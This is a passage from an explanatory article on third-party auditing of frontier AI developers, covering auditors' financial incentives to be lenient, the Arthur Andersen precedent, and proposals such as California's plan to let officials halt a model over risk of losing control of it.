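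The objection to private auditors is that they compete for clients and so gain by being easy on them. Suppose a developer pays an auditor 3 million dollars a year and would normally stay for five years, making the contract worth 15 million. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing that contract by 20 percentage points, it costs the auditor 3 million on average. But an auditor caught being dishonest could lose its licence, and with it all its clients. With six such clients it would lose 90 million, so it does better by staying honest if the chance of being caught is above about 3.3 percent. With only one client, the chance would have to be above 20 percent.

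Large auditors with many clients should be harder to influence, but there are few frontier AI companies to audit. A firm that also audited banks or hospitals would have more to lose from a biased audit, though it might be less skilled at testing AI.

The Transparency Coalition argues that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, citing the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. That risk did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, even though it had many other clients to lose, perhaps because the partners responsible for Enron stood to lose more if Enron left than the firm as a whole did. Withdrawing the licences of individual auditors, as well as those of their firms, might deter such partners better.

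### What happens after a bad finding

Even an honest report changes little if the company can ignore it. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Broadband Breakfast reports. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that AI evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want, and that effective assessment needs careful regulatory design. The Center sets out its conditions for effective assessment in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

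A paper she co-wrote in September also warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers. It adds that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A developer that helps define an audit's scope can therefore leave out its own most likely failures and still pass an honest audit.

California's November report includes the strongest consequence of any current plan. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law, and legislators return only on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to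 follow through.

An auditor is more likely to find that a developer skipped a test or left a known weakness in place than to find an imminent catastrophe. Officials would struggle to justify an emergency shutdown over such a lapse. In June, Amodei proposed a more useful response, blocking the release of any model that fails its tests until it meets the required standard. The developer would then lose money each week it left the fault unrepaired, but it would also have a much stronger reason to want a lenient auditor.
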